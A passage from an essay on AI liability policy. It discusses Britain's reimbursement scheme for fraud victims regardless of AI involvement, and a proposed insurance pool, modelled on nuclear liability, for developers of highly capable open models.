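Some funds should cover more than harm from AI, because otherwise victims would always have to prove that a model was involved. Britain has a simpler arrangement for fraud. Since October 2024, payment companies have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Several hundred victims who had lost $10 million between them would probably get most of it back under this scheme, whether the fraudster used Heron, another model or no AI at all. For ordinary crimes, this seems better than asking each victim to find out which model was used and which models it was built from.

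More capable models would strain all these arrangements. A developer with $50 million in assets loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so liability gives it no additional incentive to prevent the larger one. American law addresses a similar problem with nuclear operators by requiring them to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. It could require developers of the most capable open models to join a similar scheme before publishing. The pool would give each member a reason to object to another's reckless release, but it would need to include the Chinese developers that publish most of the leading open models.
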